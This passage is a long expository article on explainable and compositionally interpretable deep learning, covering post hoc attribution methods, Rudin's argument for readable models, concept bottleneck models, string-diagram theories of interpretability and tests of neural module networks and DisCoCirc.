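# Causal and compositional structure in explainable deep learning models that people can inspect and correct

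## Opaque networks, named parts and corrections

In deep learning, a developer chooses the layout of a neural network, a large mathematical function built from many simple units, instead of writing rules for the software to follow. A training procedure then adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs match a set of examples. These networks can grade x-rays or write text, and the people who rely on them often want to know why a network gave a particular answer.

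Explainable AI tries to give reasons for a model's outputs. Its most popular methods produce an explanation after training and leave the model unchanged. Some researchers instead propose building the model from parts that each have a meaning, connected so that a person can see which parts affect which others. That person could then read the intermediate steps, correct any wrong value and have the model recompute its answer.

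### Known weights, unknown methods

The developer of a network can look up every weight and repeat every step of the arithmetic. Geiger, Potts and Icard (2023) point out in *Causal Abstraction for Faithful Model Interpretation* that this gives perfect knowledge of how each component affects the others, so in one sense a black box is easy to explain. But the explanation would be an enormous list of multiplications that wouldn't help anyone understand the network better.

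The difficulty starts with training. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) observes that developers design the training process, not the abilities it produces. A network can therefore learn a method that is foreign to people. One small network learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. A person would add and carry, but the network used a procedure based on Fourier transforms, which break a signal into waves. Researchers understood the procedure only in retrospect.

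It is hard to make a network understandable by labeling its components, because a single component often has several roles. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), explains that a single neuron, one unit of the network, often responds strongly to several things that look unrelated to a person. One proposed reason is that a network can represent more features than it has dimensions, provided that few of them are active at once, so different features share the same neurons. Sharkey and colleagues report that attention heads, larger units that move information between positions in a text, also mix several roles, and that some representations may spread over several layers.

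### Explanations added after training

A post hoc explanation is an account of a model's behaviour produced after training, without changing the model. For image classifiers, it is usually a saliency map, which estimates how much a slight change to each pixel would change the score for a given label and highlights the pixels with the largest effect. For data in a table, such as loan files, it is usually a list of feature importances. SHAP, a popular method, divides the gap between one applicant's score and the average score among the features. For example, it might attribute a loss of 20 points to missed payments and a gain of 5 to a steady income. LIME, an alternative, fits a simple model to the original model's behaviour near one input and takes the importances from that simple model.

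These methods are quick and work on existing models, and Barez and colleagues consider them useful for debugging and first audits. They don't show what the network did with the inputs that mattered. Geiger and colleagues note that LIME and SHAP depend only on inputs and outputs, so two networks that behave the same way get the same explanation even if their internal workings differ.

Feature attribution methods can be wrong even about which inputs mattered. They often give conflicting results for the same prediction, and researchers have found that some are insensitive to the model's parameters. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) cites a mathematical result showing that, under sufficiently general assumptions, a large positive score from the classical methods does not imply that the feature is important to the prediction.

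Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, trace these failures to the training objective. Ordinary training rewards only correct predictions. When an explanation method blanks out a word to measure its importance, a network that wasn't trained on blanked-out words has to extrapolate, and the measurement partly reflects that extrapolation. The paper comes from Guide Labs, which builds language models with named concepts and so has an interest in the conclusion, but the point about blanked-out inputs doesn't depend on that interest.

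### Rudin's case for models that are readable by design

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that people should use readable models instead of trying to explain black boxes when a decision can take away someone's liberty or harm their health. She defines a black box as a function that is too complicated for anyone to follow or that its owner keeps secret. A readable model has a restricted form that a person can follow, such as a short list of rules.

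Her central argument is that a separate explanation of a black box cannot be completely faithful, meaning that it cannot fully match the computation that produced the answer. If it did, it would be the same model, and nobody would need the black box. A separate explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases. If it agrees with the black box on 90 per cent of cases, a user looking at one case cannot tell whether it is among the 10 per cent where they disagree.

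An explanation can predict a black box's outputs well while using different inputs, so agreement on outputs is not enough to show how the black box works. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS scores with a linear model that depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. But age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, and COMPAS may depend on race only through those correlations. Rudin also complains that saliency maps leave out too much. She shows two maps for one photograph of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same.

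Rudin rejects the standard objection that readable models must predict less well, above all for data whose columns already mean something. On records from Broward County, Florida, a model with three rules had error rates similar to those of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 inputs. The rules predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. She suggested banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable model exists. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) suggests that such models often exist, particularly when the outcomes are noisy, because many different models can fit the same data about equally well, which leaves room to pick a readable one.

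COMPAS is a weaker precedent for deep learning than it looks, since only secrecy makes it a black box. Rudin herself says that its documentation describes a model that would otherwise be readable. Selbæk and Hammer (2026) ran a broader test in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*. On 13 datasets, they compared black boxes with a readable model that adds up one curve per feature, and with a predictor that they rebuilt from SHAP explanations alone. They measured AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing. The black boxes averaged 0.917, the readable model 0.900 and the rebuilt predictor 0.895.

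Selbæk and Hammer read this as leaning against Rudin, because the readable model is somewhat less accurate than the black boxes and the explanations carry nearly as much information about the task as the readable model does. That seems fair on accuracy, but their figures support Rudin on faithfulness. Even after they refitted the SHAP predictor's weights, it accounted for only about 82 per cent of the variance in the black boxes' scores. An explanation can be nearly as good at the task as the model it explains and still differ from that model on many individual cases.

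*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) rejects the demand that explanations be faithful to how a model works. Human experts often give reasons that do not match how they reached a judgement, and people rely on them anyway. An approximate explanation might likewise help a doctor predict when a system will fail. Measurements of the model alone cannot show whether it does, because the answer depends on doctors.

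Rudin's rule list is also limited to inputs that already have names, such as age and number of prior offences, but an x-ray consists of pixels. To make an x-ray model readable in a similar way, someone has to put named quantities between the pixels and the answer.

### Composition

Naming the intermediate quantities in a calculation makes errors easier to find and correct. Take a restaurant bill, where one step adds up the prices of the dishes, a second adds a 10 per cent tip, and a third divides the total by the number of diners. If the dishes cost 80 euros and four people ate, each owes 22. Now suppose the waiter enters one 10-euro dish twice, so the subtotal becomes 90 and the share 24.75. It is hard to tell what went wrong from the share alone, but a diner who sees the subtotal can check it against the menu, replace 90 with 80 and redo the later steps without changing the tip rule or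 the division. The order of the steps also shows that the number of diners cannot have caused the wrong subtotal, because the subtotal is calculated without it.

This is composition, meaning that the whole calculation consists of its parts and the connections between them. In *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI*, Tull, Lorenz and colleagues (2024) build a general theory on this idea using formal diagrams of boxes and wires, and call a model described this way a compositional model. An ordinary neural network qualifies, since its layers are parts and its connections are known, but it typically lacks an interpretation, which assigns human meanings to the parts and the values they take. For instance, a variable might stand for brightness, with 0 meaning dark and 1 meaning bright. A compositional model is compositionally interpretable if every part has an interpretation, as in the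 restaurant bill.

### Setting a variable and observing it

Correcting the subtotal was a causal act, which causal models can describe exactly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* traces these models to the 1920s, especially to the work of the American biologist and statistician Sewall Wright. A causal model consists of variables, a list of which variables directly affect which, and a rule for each variable that gives its value, or the probability of each value, from its direct causes.

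In a hypothetical example with three variables, air pressure affects both the reading on a barometer and whether a storm follows, and there are no other connections. Pressure is low on 30 days in 100. The barometer reads "low" on 90 per cent of the low-pressure days and, through error, on 10 per cent of the others. A storm follows 80 per cent of the low-pressure days and 10 per cent of the others.

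Someone who observes a low reading has learned something about the pressure. Of 100 days, 34 show a low reading, and pressure really is low on 27 of them. Storms follow on about 22 of the 34, so the chance of a storm given the reading is about 66 per cent. Someone who pushes the needle to "low" by hand has learned nothing about the pressure. The chance of a storm stays where it was, at 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 31 per cent. In the usual notation,

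P(storm | reading = low) ≈ 0.66, while P(storm | do(reading = low)) = 0.31.

The "do" marks an intervention. Intervening on a variable means replacing its rule with a fixed value and recomputing everything that depends on it under the other rules, which stay the same. Neural networks suit this treatment well because their units are variables, their weights supply the rules, and researchers can measure and set any unit exactly. Geiger and colleagues contrast this level of access with the weather and the brain.

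### Named concepts in the middle of a network

The concept bottleneck model brings these ideas together. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived an older design and wrote it as

y = f(g(x)).

In their medical example, x is an x-ray of a knee. The function g predicts ten concepts that radiologists use, including bone spurs and the narrowing of the joint space. The function f computes y, the severity of the arthritis, from only those ten values. A radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is an image artefact can change that value, and f recomputes the severity.

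For a correction to take full effect, f must receive only the concepts. If a network instead predicted concepts and severity side by side from the same x-ray, a radiologist could read the concepts just as easily, but changing one would not affect the severity, because the severity prediction would not depend on the concepts. If f received both the x-ray and the concepts, changing a concept would have some effect, but f could still get information about the same bone spur from the x-ray.

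A bottleneck makes one layer readable but leaves much of the rest of the model unchanged. In these experiments, g was an ordinary deep network, so the radiologist can see that the model predicted a bone spur but not what in the image led to that prediction. For the knee task, f was also a neural network, though a small one. For a second task, identifying 200 species of bird from 112 attributes such as wing colour, f was a single layer of weighted sums, which a reader could inspect with some patience. The designers must also choose the concepts in advance, which Barez and colleagues consider a drawback when the concern is a fault that nobody has anticipated.

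An intervention on a bottleneck changes a value in the model, not the patient's condition. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which might accompany arthritis without causing it. In that case, inducing swelling in a healthy knee would not produce arthritis. But the model predicts severity from the swelling value, so replacing a wrong value with the right one can still improve the prediction.

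### Readable steps, working corrections and better decisions

Advocates of models that people can inspect and correct often treat three claims as one: that a person can read the intermediate steps, that correcting a step changes the answer as it should, and that people make better decisions when they read and correct the steps. Any of these claims can be true while another is false, and they need different evidence.

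Readability depends on whether the names are accurate. Researchers can check a name by comparing the model's concept values with human labels on images it has not seen. A poor match means the name is wrong, but even with a good match, the variable may carry information that its name leaves out. Madsen and colleagues describe a variable labelled "sports" that also carries information about gender. Someone could predict exactly how changing it would affect the output and still misunderstand what it stands for. A test of readability therefore has to look for unlabelled content as well. It also has to include human readers, because a high score does not guarantee that people can use an explanation. Selbæk and Hammer note that an explanation spread over forty features would score well on their own measure but be useless in practice.

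In a strict bottleneck, f, which predicts the answer from the concepts, always receives the corrected value. The new answer may still be no closer to the truth, because f may have learned a poor rule, or one that suits the habitual errors of the concept predictor g better than the correct values. A natural way to test whether corrections work is to take cases with known answers, replace wrong concept values with right ones and count how many answers improve. Koh and colleagues simulated this by copying the true values from the dataset, without involving a radiologist.

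Such a simulation assumes that the user always supplies the true value. A real user may overlook a wrong value, change a right one, or run out of time, so the claim about better decisions needs experiments that compare people who have the tool with people who do not. Results for post hoc explanations are mixed. Hatherley and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Senoner and colleagues in which radiologists working with an AI system were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions when they also saw saliency maps. They also cite a 2021 study by Jesus and colleagues in which people and AI together sometimes did worse with explanations than without them. Experiments should count right decisions rather than rely on whether users say they trust the system, because a 2019 study by Eiband and colleagues found that explanations with no content produced about as much self-reported trust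 as real ones.

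## The formal argument that structure makes a model explainable

Tull and colleagues at the quantum computing company Quantinuum turn the idea behind the restaurant bill into a definition that applies to any AI model. They describe three kinds of explanation that become possible when a model meets the definition. They use category theory, a branch of mathematics about processes and how they combine, but a reader can follow most of the argument from the diagrams.

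### A diagram and the computation behind it

In a string diagram, a wire stands for a variable, and a box stands for a process that turns its input wires into output wires. Joining the output of one box to the input of another means doing one process and then the other. Placing two boxes side by side means doing both independently. A wire can also split, which copies its value, or stop, which discards it.

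One of the paper's examples predicts how slippery the ground is outside a house. The season wire splits in two. One branch enters a box that determines whether the sprinkler is on, and the other enters a box that gives the average rainfall. Both results go into a box that works out how wet the ground is, and a last box turns wetness into slipperiness:

slipperiness = k(h(f(season), g(season))).

Here f is the sprinkler rule, g the rainfall rule, h the rule for total moisture and k the rule for slipperiness.

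The diagram alone only shows what feeds into what. To get a working model, someone has to choose the possible values of each wire and an actual process for each box. The season might take four values, the sprinkler 0 or 1, and rainfall any number. If F is the mapping from the diagram to these choices, it has to respect the wiring:

F(f, then g) = F(f), then F(g)

F(f beside g) = F(f) beside F(g)

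Running the boxes separately and connecting them as in the drawing must give the same result as running the whole model. Mathematicians call a mapping with this property a functor. A compositional model consists of the wires and boxes, a type of computation to carry them out, and the functor that maps the first to the second.

Because the diagram is separate from the computation, one diagram can have several implementations. Its boxes could be fixed functions, tables of probabilities, neural networks or circuits on a quantum computer. There can also be several diagrams of the same model. For example, a developer can draw a network neuron by neuron, layer by layer, or as a single box from input to output.

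### Names for parts and names for values

The interpretation of a compositional model has two layers. An abstract interpretation gives the wires and boxes names, such as "sprinkler" or "average rainfall". A concrete interpretation gives meaning to the values that flow through them, so that 1 on the sprinkler wire means "on" and 12 on the rain wire means 12 millimetres. The meaning of a value depends on its wire, because 0.5 could be a brightness on one wire and a size on another. The two layers must also agree, so if a box is named "average rainfall", the function that implements it must have that name too.

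A model is compositionally interpretable when every wire and every box has an abstract interpretation. Tull and colleagues consider such interpretations most useful when the values have meanings too, but they don't require this, so the definition is easy to satisfy. In a recurrent neural network, an older kind of language model, each word updates a long list of numbers. Labelling the list "meaning" and each update with its word gives every part a name, but nobody can say what a particular list of numbers means. Tull and colleagues accept this labelling, though they call "meaning" a somewhat vague interpretation. The definition, taken literally, would also admit an x-ray classifier drawn as a single box labelled "diagnosis".

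Tull and colleagues clearly don't want to count such cases as successes, and they stress models with "rich" structure, in which many meaningful parts can combine in many ways. They judge richness by what a person can compute with the parts. The parts of a simple linear model for loans only turn inputs into outputs, while those of a causal model also let a person compute the effects of interventions. But they explain richness through examples and leave a general definition to future work.

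### Which models qualify

A linear model multiplies each input by a weight, then adds the results and a constant. Its diagram has one box for each weight and one for the addition. The inputs are usually named quantities, such as age or income, and each weight is the strength of the association between its input and the output, so every part has a meaning.

Decision trees take a little more work to draw. One tree in the paper predicts bike rentals. It first checks whether at most 400 days have passed since 2011. If so, it checks whether at most 100 have passed; if not, it checks whether the temperature is at least 11 degrees. In the diagram, each check is a box that sends the data down both branches, with a flag that is true only on the branch matching the result. Each of the four endpoints outputs its prediction if its flag is true and 0 otherwise, and a final box adds the four outputs. On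 day 250, only the endpoint for days 101 to 400 has a true flag, so the sum is that endpoint's prediction. The checks in the diagram are the same yes-or-no questions that make a tree readable.

Causal models qualify as explainable if their variables have names. In one example, age affects background conditions such as education, these conditions affect whether a person smokes, and all three affect whether the person gets lung cancer. In a diagram of the model, each box represents the rule for one variable. Sometimes researchers add a variable only because there may be an unknown common cause. Such a variable has no meaning to anyone, so the interpretation is incomplete.

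The transformer, the design behind most current language models, also has an exact diagram. Each of its attention heads uses learned weights to compute three vectors for every word, called a query, a key and a value. The head compares queries with keys and uses the results to set how much of each value to mix in. These names describe the arithmetic but not what the numbers represent. Only the words going in and the predictions coming out have a meaning by default, so the transformer does not qualify.

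Researchers could try to find meanings for a network's inner parts after training. Tull and colleagues agree that succeeding would make the model compositionally interpretable, but they think success is unlikely. Training does not reward a network for using human concepts, and dropout, a technique that switches off random units during training, tends to spread information over many units. But only tests on trained networks can settle whether they have readable parts.

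### Three explanations of one sentence

DisCoCirc, a method for turning text into diagrams, is a small test case for all three kinds of explanation. Each person in the text is a wire, and each verb is a box on the wires of the people involved. In "Alice hired Bob and then spoke to Claire", the box "hired" acts on Alice and Bob, and then the box "spoke to" acts on Alice and Claire. A question is another box at the end. "Does Bob have a job?" uses only Bob's wire, and the model discards the other two.

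A no-influence argument shows that Claire cannot affect the answer. The model discards Alice's and Claire's wires at the end, so it uses neither output of "spoke to". Discarding all of a process's outputs is equivalent to discarding its inputs without running it, so one can erase that box and discard its inputs instead. Claire's starting value is then discarded immediately, and only Alice, Bob, "hired" and the question remain. This conclusion holds whatever the boxes learned in training, and one can check it without running the model.

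The argument depends on the order of the boxes and on the question. In "Alice spoke to Claire and then hired Bob", a path runs from Claire through Alice to Bob, so Claire might affect the answer. In the original sentence, she might affect the answer to "Does Bob work for Alice?", because that question also takes Alice's wire as input. A path makes influence possible but not certain, because a box's output may not depend on all its inputs. In a typical neural network, every unit in a layer feeds every unit in the next, so the diagram rules out almost no influences. If the software that parses the sentence connects the wrong people, the argument is still valid for the model but misleading about the sentence.

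Diagram surgery means replacing one part of the diagram and recomputing the answer. Replacing "hired" with "fired" tests whether the answer depends on the verb in the way its name suggests. Bob should now be without a job, so if the answer stays "yes", either the two verb boxes change Bob's wire in much the same way or the question box doesn't detect the difference. Replacing "spoke to" with "shouted at" must leave the answer exactly the same, because of the no-influence argument.

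When a word is changed in a DisCoCirc diagram, people can see which part of the computation has changed, whereas in a transformer the new word can alter values throughout the network. Surgery also works on parts that don't correspond to an input, and it can do more than set a variable to a fixed value. In the smoking example, Tull and colleagues replace the rule for smoking with one in which people under 21 have a 90 per cent probability of not smoking and older people behave as before, which could represent a public health policy.

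A rewrite explanation uses equations that hold for the boxes to prove that one diagram equals a simpler one. In the paper's toy example, Alice is with Bob, who is in the garden. Under one equation, if X is in or with Y, the answer to "Where is X?" is Y. Applying it twice leads from Alice to Bob to the garden. For the hiring sentence, a suitable equation would make "yes" the answer to whether X has a job right after "Y hired X", whatever X and Y were like before. Erasing "spoke to" as above and then applying this equation leaves "yes". Unlike surgery on one sentence, which tests only that sentence, the proof covers every pair of people.

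The difficulty is finding equations that are true of a trained model. Developers can look for them after training, reward the model for satisfying them during training, or build them into the model. Equations that are found afterward or rewarded during training usually hold only approximately, and the errors add up. Suppose the boxes work with probabilities, and a proof uses three equations that are each off by at most 2 percentage points. The conclusion is then off by at most 6 points, because passing probabilities through more boxes cannot increase the error. In a neural network, a later box can magnify a small error, so this limit is not guaranteed.

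Tull and colleagues present rewrite explanations as the strongest of the three kinds, but they give only toy examples and do not show one working in practice. They also leave open how to train models with the necessary structure. Researchers have begun to test this by training small DisCoCirc models.

### Structure in the model and structure in the world

Even a perfect explanation of a model may be a poor guide to action. Tull and colleagues imagine a model that predicts a person's risk of a stroke within five years from age, profession, exercise habits and body mass index. It gives one person a risk of 15 per cent, which they assume is exactly right. LIME assigns importances of −0.3 to age, +0.2 to profession, +0.2 to exercise habits and −0.1 to body mass index. It would be foolish to use these numbers to plan a healthier life. In the model, one can change exercise and hold body mass index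 fixed, but in reality more exercise may also change body mass index. The model may also rely on a correlation that isn't causal. A better explanation method wouldn't help, because the model never learned what happens when people change their habits.

In their less obvious example, a bank rejects a loan applicant and says that the applicant would have got the loan with £5,000 more salary and two pets. This is a counterfactual explanation, which describes a similar input that would have produced a different output. The bank's model decides who gets a loan, so the explanation seems to be about the world, but the model's rule need not match the causes of repayment. An applicant could buy two pets and get the loan without becoming any more likely to repay it. Changing one part of the input can also change others, so an applicant who follows the advice may not end up with the input the bank described.

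To guide action, a model needs connections that match those in the world. A causal model of strokes would include the effect of exercise on body mass index, so intervening on exercise would also update body mass index. Building such a model takes causal knowledge that a table of patient data alone usually cannot supply. Correcting a mistyped body mass index doesn't require such a match, just as correcting the swelling value in the knee model didn't.

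### Whether size matters

Tull and colleagues treat interpretability and simplicity as separate properties. They consider a huge rule-based model just as interpretable as a small one if every part and value has a meaning, although a reader might need software to trace its decisions. Other researchers usually call a linear model or a set of rules interpretable only if it is small.

A decision tree with 20 levels of yes-or-no questions has 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, endpoints. A person who wants to know why it refused one loan has to read only 20 answers, which supports the claim that structure makes a model explainable. Finding out whether the tree ever refuses someone without debts could require checking hundreds of thousands of endpoints. No person would do that by hand, but software could do it exactly. The question makes sense only because the tree's conditions have names.

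A linear model with 10,000 named inputs is harder to defend as explainable, because even a single prediction can be a sum of 10,000 terms, with no short path to follow. Software could show the ten largest terms, but the other 9,990 might together outweigh them. The reader would then have a partial summary of a model too large to read, which is close to what Rudin objected to in explanations of black boxes.

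The size of a diagram also depends on how much each box contains. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (Barbiero, 2026) introduces a notation in which each diagram translates directly into code. The paper uses it to draw the main components of Steerling-8B, a language model designed to be interpretable, and the diagram translates into 33 lines of code. Such a diagram can show at a glance that a model processes each feature separately, which may be hard to see in an equation. But each symbol can stand for an enormous array of numbers, so the diagram is short partly because it omits those numbers.

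Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* that a diagram can be too large for a reader to cope with. If it grows exponentially, they say, the reader can't put all the interactions together to work out how the whole model behaves. They cite a mathematical result that offers some hope. Any function that a computer can calculate efficiently breaks down into small parts whose number grows only polynomially, much more slowly than exponentially. There could still be millions of parts, and the result doesn't show how to find them or that they will mean anything to a person.

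Tull and colleagues are right that having meaningful parts is different from having few parts. But if "interpretable" means that a person can understand the model, size also matters, and how much depends on the model's shape and the question being asked. Only experiments can show how many named parts people can handle.

### Labels that match behaviour

The x-ray classifier with a single box labelled "diagnosis" shows that naming the parts is not enough. Gauderis and colleagues start from the definitions of Tull and colleagues and ask what would make the names informative. They consider two ways of describing a part. One goes from the part's place in the diagram straight to a description. The other goes from the part to the function that implements it, and then describes what that function does. The two descriptions have to agree:

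description of the part = description of the function that implements it.

If a box in a knee model is labelled "bone spur" but its function responds to image artefacts, the label does not match the function and is wrong. Labels based only on the diagram may be wrong because nobody has checked them against behaviour. Descriptions based only on the behaviour of the whole model have the same limitation as LIME and SHAP.

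The definition by Tull and colleagues already contains this condition, and their version is better in one respect, because it allows two boxes that compute the same function to have different descriptions. Suppose a restaurant bill includes a 10 per cent tip and a 10 per cent tax on the same subtotal. The tip box and the tax box both multiply by 0.1. In the condition as Gauderis and colleagues write it, a description depends only on the function, so the two boxes would have to get the same description. Tull and colleagues avoid this by interpreting a function together with the names of its wires.

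What Gauderis and colleagues add is a test of whether a description contains enough information. "A mathematical function" is a true description of every box and useless for all of them. They therefore require that someone could rebuild each part's function from its description, with an error no larger than a chosen tolerance ε:

distance(original function, rebuilt function) ≤ ε, for every part.

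The "diagnosis" box fails because nobody could rebuild an x-ray classifier from one word, whereas a box labeled "multiply the subtotal by 0.1" passes because someone could rebuild it from the label.

The tester still has to choose how to measure the distance. One option is to compare the functions only on inputs that normally occur. Another is to include inputs that result from interventions, which Gauderis and colleagues recommend when an explanation should be causally faithful. Anyone who wants to correct a model needs this stricter version, because a correction can create a combination of values that was rare or absent in the training data. Gauderis and colleagues also note that if every part is right, the whole is right. That follows when ε is zero, but with a larger tolerance, small errors in the parts can add up or grow as the model computes the answer.

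### The shortest faithful explanation

Many explanations can pass this test, and Gauderis and colleagues prefer the shortest. They borrow the principle of minimum description length, which favours the account that takes the fewest bits to write down. The length they calculate has two parts:

total length = length of the model's description + length of its interpretation.

The model's description covers the diagram and the function in each box, while the interpretation covers what those functions mean to a particular reader. Their combined length is provably never smaller than the length of the shortest version of the explanation, so reducing it lowers the upper limit on how long the explanation has to be.

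Their worked example is a small linear model that takes 64 features and produces four scores, two for kinds of animal and two for colours. They count 8 bits for each weight and 16 for each box or wire, and compare three ways of drawing the model.

| Layout | Boxes and wires | Weights | Length of the model's description |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box for everything | 3 | 256 | 2,096 bits |
| Separate boxes, but the colour box also reads a result from the animal path | 10 | 208 | 1,824 bits |
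| Separate paths for animal and colour | 9 | 200 | 1,744 bits |

The last layout removes a connection that the colour box didn't need, which shortens the description by one wire and eight weights, or 80 bits. It is also easier to understand, because the diagram now shows that the animal path cannot affect the colour scores.

The direction of the comparison depends on how many bits each box or wire takes, though Gauderis and colleagues say the exact numbers matter less than the direction. If each box or wire took 75 bits instead of 16, the single box would take 2,273 bits and the separate paths 2,275, so the criterion would select the single box, the layout that explains least. Removing the unneeded connection would still save bits, however many each connection takes. The criterion is therefore reliable for removing parts that do nothing, but less so for deciding how finely to divide a model.

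A short description can also be hard to understand if it uses an unfamiliar method, such as the wave-based procedure for modular addition. Gauderis and colleagues allow for this by counting the length of the interpretation too. Dividing a model into simpler parts helps only if it saves at least as many bits in the model's description as it adds to the interpretation. But nobody has a general way to measure how hard a part is for a person to interpret, so in practice researchers shorten the model's description and hope that this makes the model easier to interpret.

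The hope rests on a conjecture called explanatory optimism, which holds that people can understand most of the important behaviour of a system that solves problems well. Gauderis and colleagues point out that their theorems do not depend on this conjecture. The theorems guarantee that a shorter description gives a better explanation if the coding scheme already gives shorter codes to models that are easier to interpret. The mathematics is sound, but choosing the scheme is now the difficult part, because its designer must already know what people find easy to interpret.

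### Interpretable to a particular user

Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) include the user in their definition of interpretability in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*. They criticise earlier work, including that of Tull and colleagues, for offering neither a way to verify that a model is interpretable nor principles for designing one that is. The criticism has some merit, since Tull and colleagues let the researcher or user decide which terms are meaningful.

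In mathematics, a symmetry is a change that leaves some property the same. Barbiero and colleagues propose four symmetries and hypothesise that together they are enough to define an interpretable model. One of them, inference equivariance, requires that a user can predict what the model will do. The user translates the input into familiar terms and predicts the answer with a mental model, and this prediction must always match the translated output of the real model. They consider this necessary but not sufficient for interpretability, because a user might predict the answers without understanding how the model reaches them.

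Checking every input is usually impossible. There are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible black-and-white images of 10 by 10 pixels. Information invariance therefore requires a much smaller summary of the input that keeps everything relevant to the answer. If the answer depends on the image only through ten yes-or-no concepts, there are 1,024 combinations to check.

Concept-closure invariance requires the translation to preserve meaning. Translating "black" as the French "noir" is sound because both words apply to the same objects, but translating it as "un" is not. Concept bottleneck models may not meet this requirement, because training a variable on labels for "sports" doesn't ensure that it represents only sports. Barbiero and colleagues are too generous in thinking that these models meet it by construction because they have to use the user's concepts.

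Structural invariance requires the model to have a form that the user can reason about. Barbiero and colleagues illustrate it with a model that has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each either 0 or 1. The model computes the score

α(x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂) + β

and converts it into a probability. The score is β when the inputs are equal and α + β when exactly one of them is 1. A student who can think only in weighted sums can match three of the four cases by giving each input the weight α and adding β. When both inputs are 1, however, the student gets 2α + β instead of β, and no other choice of weights fixes this unless α is zero. A researcher can also use a term that equals 1 only when both inputs are 1. Giving it the weight −2α makes every case match. The same model is therefore interpretable to the researcher but not to the student.

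Under this requirement, Barbiero and colleagues exclude models that have readable concepts but use an unrestricted deep network to get from the concepts to the answer. Koh and colleagues' bird classifier could suit a user who thinks in weighted sums, but a radiologist might understand all ten concepts in the group's knee model and still be unable to predict what its small neural network does with them. A decision tree that splits on individual pixels has simple rules, but it also fails the requirement because people don't describe images pixel by pixel.

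Gauderis and colleagues reply that such strict requirements are useful for designing new models but hard to apply to existing networks, which may satisfy none of them. They prefer a scale to a pass-or-fail test, and argue that faithful parts and short descriptions lead to similar goals. A scale is more practical for comparing two imperfect explanations of the same network. But the example of the student and the researcher shows why a single scale won't work for everyone, and Gauderis and colleagues accept that the effort of interpretation varies from reader to reader.

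Defining interpretability relative to a user also makes it harder to verify. Barbiero and colleagues assume that the mental models available to a user are already known. To show that a model is interpretable to radiologists, a developer would first have to find out how radiologists reason, and the four symmetries do not provide a method for that.

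## Inspection of small models built from separable parts

A part's label describes what the designer meant it to do, but what it actually does depends on training. Researchers have compared the intended and actual functions in several small models by examining the parts one at a time.

### Neural module networks

In *Neural Module Networks* (2015), Andreas and colleagues answered questions about images by assembling a new network for each question from reusable trained parts, called modules. According to *Survey of Visual Question Answering* (2017), one module finds a named thing in the image, such as a dog. Others move the focus to a nearby area, merge two areas, or turn the selected area into an answer, such as a colour. For "What colour is the dog?", the network could find the dog and then classify its colour, so a reader could check which area the first module selected.

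Software chose the modules by analysing the question's grammar, at first crudely. For instance, it reduced "What is standing on the field?" to "what(stand)", which leaves out the field. *Visual Question Answering* (2016), an earlier survey, notes that the method relied on hand-written rules and discarded some grammatical cues.

Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020), in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, tested whether the modules did what their names said. One of their tasks asks whether a sentence correctly describes a pair of images. For "All the dogs are black", the network runs this program:

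equal(count(find[dogs]), count(filter[black](find[dogs]))).

To check the statement that all the dogs are black, a modular network should count all the dogs, count the black ones and compare the two numbers. In one example the network correctly answered "false", but its "find" module missed a dog because it had taken over part of the "filter" module's job. Anyone reading the steps would have got a wrong account of how the network reached its answer.

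To test the modules systematically, people marked the correct intermediate outputs for 536 image examples and 215 questions about text. Training on final answers alone did not make the modules do their named jobs, even when the researchers supplied the correct program for each image example. A correct final count provides very little information about which parts of the image the "find" module should have selected.

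The design of one module can also affect the others. When "count" had access to the image features, it could learn to find and filter dogs by itself, which made the other modules less faithful. A "count" module that only adds up probabilities can't do this, but it would count 20 image regions with a 5 per cent probability each as one dog. Subramanian and colleagues tried a compromise with fewer than 300 adjustable numbers, which learns to ignore overlapping and unlikely regions without seeing the image features. Leaving out a module causes a similar problem. If no module picks the largest number, "find[touchdown]" has to learn to return only the longest touchdown.

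The modules became much more faithful, with little loss of accuracy, when the researchers restricted the modules' design and first trained "find" and "filter" on labelled image regions. *Neuro-Symbolic VQA* (2021), a review, points out that labelling takes extra work and that restricted modules can learn less.

Unfaithful modules are a problem for corrections too. Suppose "find" returns only black dogs and "filter" has learned to pass them on unchanged. If a user corrects the output of "find" to include every dog, "filter" may pass them all on, and the correction would then cause a wrong answer.

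### Turning a story into a circuit

DisCoCirc restricts its parts more tightly. A verb's box receives only the wires of the people involved, so it has no access to the rest of the story and can't perform another box's function.

Duneau, Bruhn and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable and interpretable quantum natural language processing*, trained DisCoCirc models on short stories about people walking. In one story, Bob sets off west, Alice north and John south. Alice then turns right and John turns left. Bob follows Alice, then heads in the opposite direction from John. The question is whether Bob and Alice are going in the same direction. They aren't, because Bob is now walking west and Alice east.

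In these models, each wire carries one qubit, the basic unit of a quantum computer. One can picture a qubit's state as a point on a sphere. "Walks north" moves the point to a particular place, "turns left" rotates it, and "follows" acts on two people's qubits. Training adjusts the angles of these operations. The model uses the same box for a word wherever it appears, so it can use boxes it learned on short stories to build a circuit for a long one.

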